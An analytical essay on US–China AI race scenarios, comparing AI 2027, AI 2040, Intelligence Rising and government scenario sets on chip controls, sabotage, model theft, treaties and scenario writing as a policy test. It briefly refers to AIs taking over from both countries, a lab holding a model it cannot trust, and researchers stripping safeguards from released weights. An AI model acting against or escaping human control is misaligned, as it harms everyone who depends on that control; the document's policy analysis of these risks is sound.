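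The same ending might no longer fit. If enforcement were weak, America would have almost no lead by 2030, and OpenBrain's leaders could not tell the President that they were winning. DeepCent might instead be the company with a suspicious model and an American rival two months behind, and its leaders could use the same argument against a pause.

Chip controls affect which country leads much more than they affect whether humans stay in control. "Why America Wins" says that small differences in enforcement could determine whether America or China totally dominates the future. In the race ending, though, neither country dominates, because the AIs take over from both. To benefit from a lasting advantage in chips, America would also have to build an AI it could trust.

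### If sabotage favors the attacker

*AI 2027* assumes that American and Chinese sabotage roughly cancel out. One of its authors, replying to a reader, called this assumption uncertain and said the story could change "quite a bit" if attackers had the advantage. Each side could then slow the other down a great deal, much as MAIM's supporters expect.

If both companies were delayed equally, DeepCent would still be two months behind, but OpenBrain's safety team would have more time. The delays might not be equal, though. China has most of its compute at one site by August 2027, which helps it only while the site's defenses hold, and a single successful attack could stop most of DeepCent's work.

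*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of AI security, warns that American data centers rely on key components made in China, many of which an adversary could compromise. It also says that powers other than China have probably penetrated American labs.

*AI 2040* includes a short scenario in which America uses sabotage to gain time. The President merges the major American labs into one project, and other governments cannot check what it is doing. America and its rival move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the President must choose between handing control to AIs and escalating toward war.

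Lifland thinks this policy is more likely than racing to avoid an AI takeover, but the authors still consider it much worse than a verified slowdown, mainly because of the risk of war. The extra time has value only if someone uses it to make AI safer, and they also worry that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

If attacks succeeded easily, a follower could also cut short the leads that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want. America and China would use this vulnerability to enforce the treaty proposed in *AI 2040*. Each would build new data centers in a country where it could not easily defend them from the other, for example with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the treaty collapsed, both would lose their new compute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes this as a version of MAIM.

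### How easy theft supports opposite policies

Writers who agree that American labs are easy to steal from draw different conclusions. Aschenbrenner and *America's Superintelligence Project* argue for securing the labs so that America can keep a lasting advantage. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited the same weakness to argue for slowing American labs down, because China would then have fewer strong American models to distill and fewer advanced methods to steal, and its progress would slow too. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

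One proposal would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. A company's newest model would then do less to extend its lead, because it could not immediately help build the next one.

*AI 2040* takes a third approach, making most research public under a treaty. Spies would have little left to steal, and each country could see how the other trained its models. The treaty would rely on controlling chips and data centers, and would discourage new algorithms in favor of larger training runs. Hamamoto explains that a government can switch off a data center, but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

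The effects of locking down and slowing down both depend on how much of China's progress comes from America. Suppose America is six months ahead and halves its research speed. If China's progress is entirely its own, it catches up in a year. If half of it comes from American models and methods, China slows by a quarter and catches up in two years. If all of it comes from America, China slows as much as America does and never catches up.

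The evidence that Chinese labs have invented useful designs of their own therefore counts against both policies.

A treaty is less sensitive to that evidence, but it would fail if someone could build a dangerous AI with a small number of hidden chips. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make this possible, and wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research. One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Astral Codex Ten reports the authors' estimate that even if China hid 1.5% of its chips, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A much better algorithm could shorten that time.

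China's willingness to sign a treaty also depends on its position in the race. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is currently losing. If China had caught up through theft, or moved ahead in the 2030s, it would have less to gain from a treaty. America would then have more reason to want one but less to offer. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects more generally that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites or who sets the limits.

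A government could pursue some of these policies together before deciding whether to seek a treaty. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, for example, recommends building a data center whose use outsiders can verify, improving defenses against cyberattacks and extending America's lead. The government would eventually have to choose between a treaty and extending its lead, because a treaty that slowed both countries equally would let neither pull further ahead.

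### Other scenarios and war games

*AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises, in which each player decided what a government, company or other actor would do. It gives the number of exercises but not the result of each, and it leaves out many other branches of the story that were explored. Readers therefore can't tell how often China stole a model or America agreed to pause, or whether the published plot was a typical outcome.

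Intelligence Rising, an older tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI, has a fuller public record. Its three lead facilitators published lessons from nearly four years of games that began in September 2020, with a list of the games they considered. They found that races were destabilizing, that cybersecurity was critical, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. These are patterns the facilitators noticed, not results of controlled tests in which one assumption changed and everything else stayed the same.

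*The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, varies the assumptions more openly. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ in whether AI progress speeds up or levels off, and in whether one actor or many control the best systems.

In its "Plateau" scenario, AI runs short of good training data and progress slows in 2026. American and Chinese officials come to believe that AI won't give either side a decisive military advantage, and most talk of an arms race fades. In one ending, an American company makes a breakthrough in 2027 anyway. Competitors hire some of its researchers and learn how it was done. A second American company matches the model within four months, so the lead disappears even without Chinese theft.

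The second company releases its model's weights with safeguards against misuse. By December a group of researchers has removed the safeguards, and criminals use the model for a wave of hacking. A short lead is dangerous here because so many people have the model, whereas in *AI 2027* the danger comes from a company's fear of losing to China.

The Centre for Future Generations has published its full narratives and methods, so readers can examine its assumptions. But its scenarios change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produced each result. The Centre also received informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team, so any agreement between its scenarios and *AI 2027* is not independent confirmation.

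Governments and policy researchers have built similar sets of scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five possible futures. It leaves out new British policies so that officials can test their own ideas against each future. RAND describes eight geopolitical outcomes of AGI, only some of which favor the United States. The outcomes depend partly on how centralized AGI development is. These sets help governments find policies that work in several futures, but they don't show which future is most likely.

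### What writing a scenario can test

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it works. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests. The policy probably has a serious weakness if the writer can't get it to solve the main problem.

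The post applies this test to the goal of winning an AI race. It quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead. America could hack Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology or simply enjoy faster growth. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic say a lead would provide time for safety and bargaining, but neither describes in detail how a company would use it that way while its American competitors keep going.

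A law making companies pay for harm caused by their AI might discourage some dangerous products. It would have little effect on OpenBrain at the branching point in *AI 2027*, where the company has to choose between using a model it can't trust and losing its lead. According to the post, such a law could still be useful if the main danger were misuse, or if the law were one part of a larger plan.

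The AI Futures Project planned for America and China to pause before AI could fully automate coding, then realized that much of the technology needed to verify the pause didn't exist. It added a crash program earlier in the scenario to develop that technology.

A scenario doesn't show which details are essential or how confident its authors are in each one. Writing a detailed scenario can also lead its authors to overestimate how likely it is, because people tend to judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them. The AI Futures Project recommends writing several scenarios with different starting conditions and favoring policies that work in many of them.

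An author can also make a policy succeed by assuming away its hardest obstacle. Friedman criticizes *AI 2040* for this, because it presents America's decision to seek a treaty as part of its recommendation. Writing the scenario can reveal what inspectors would need and how China might respond, but it can't show that an American president would propose the treaty.
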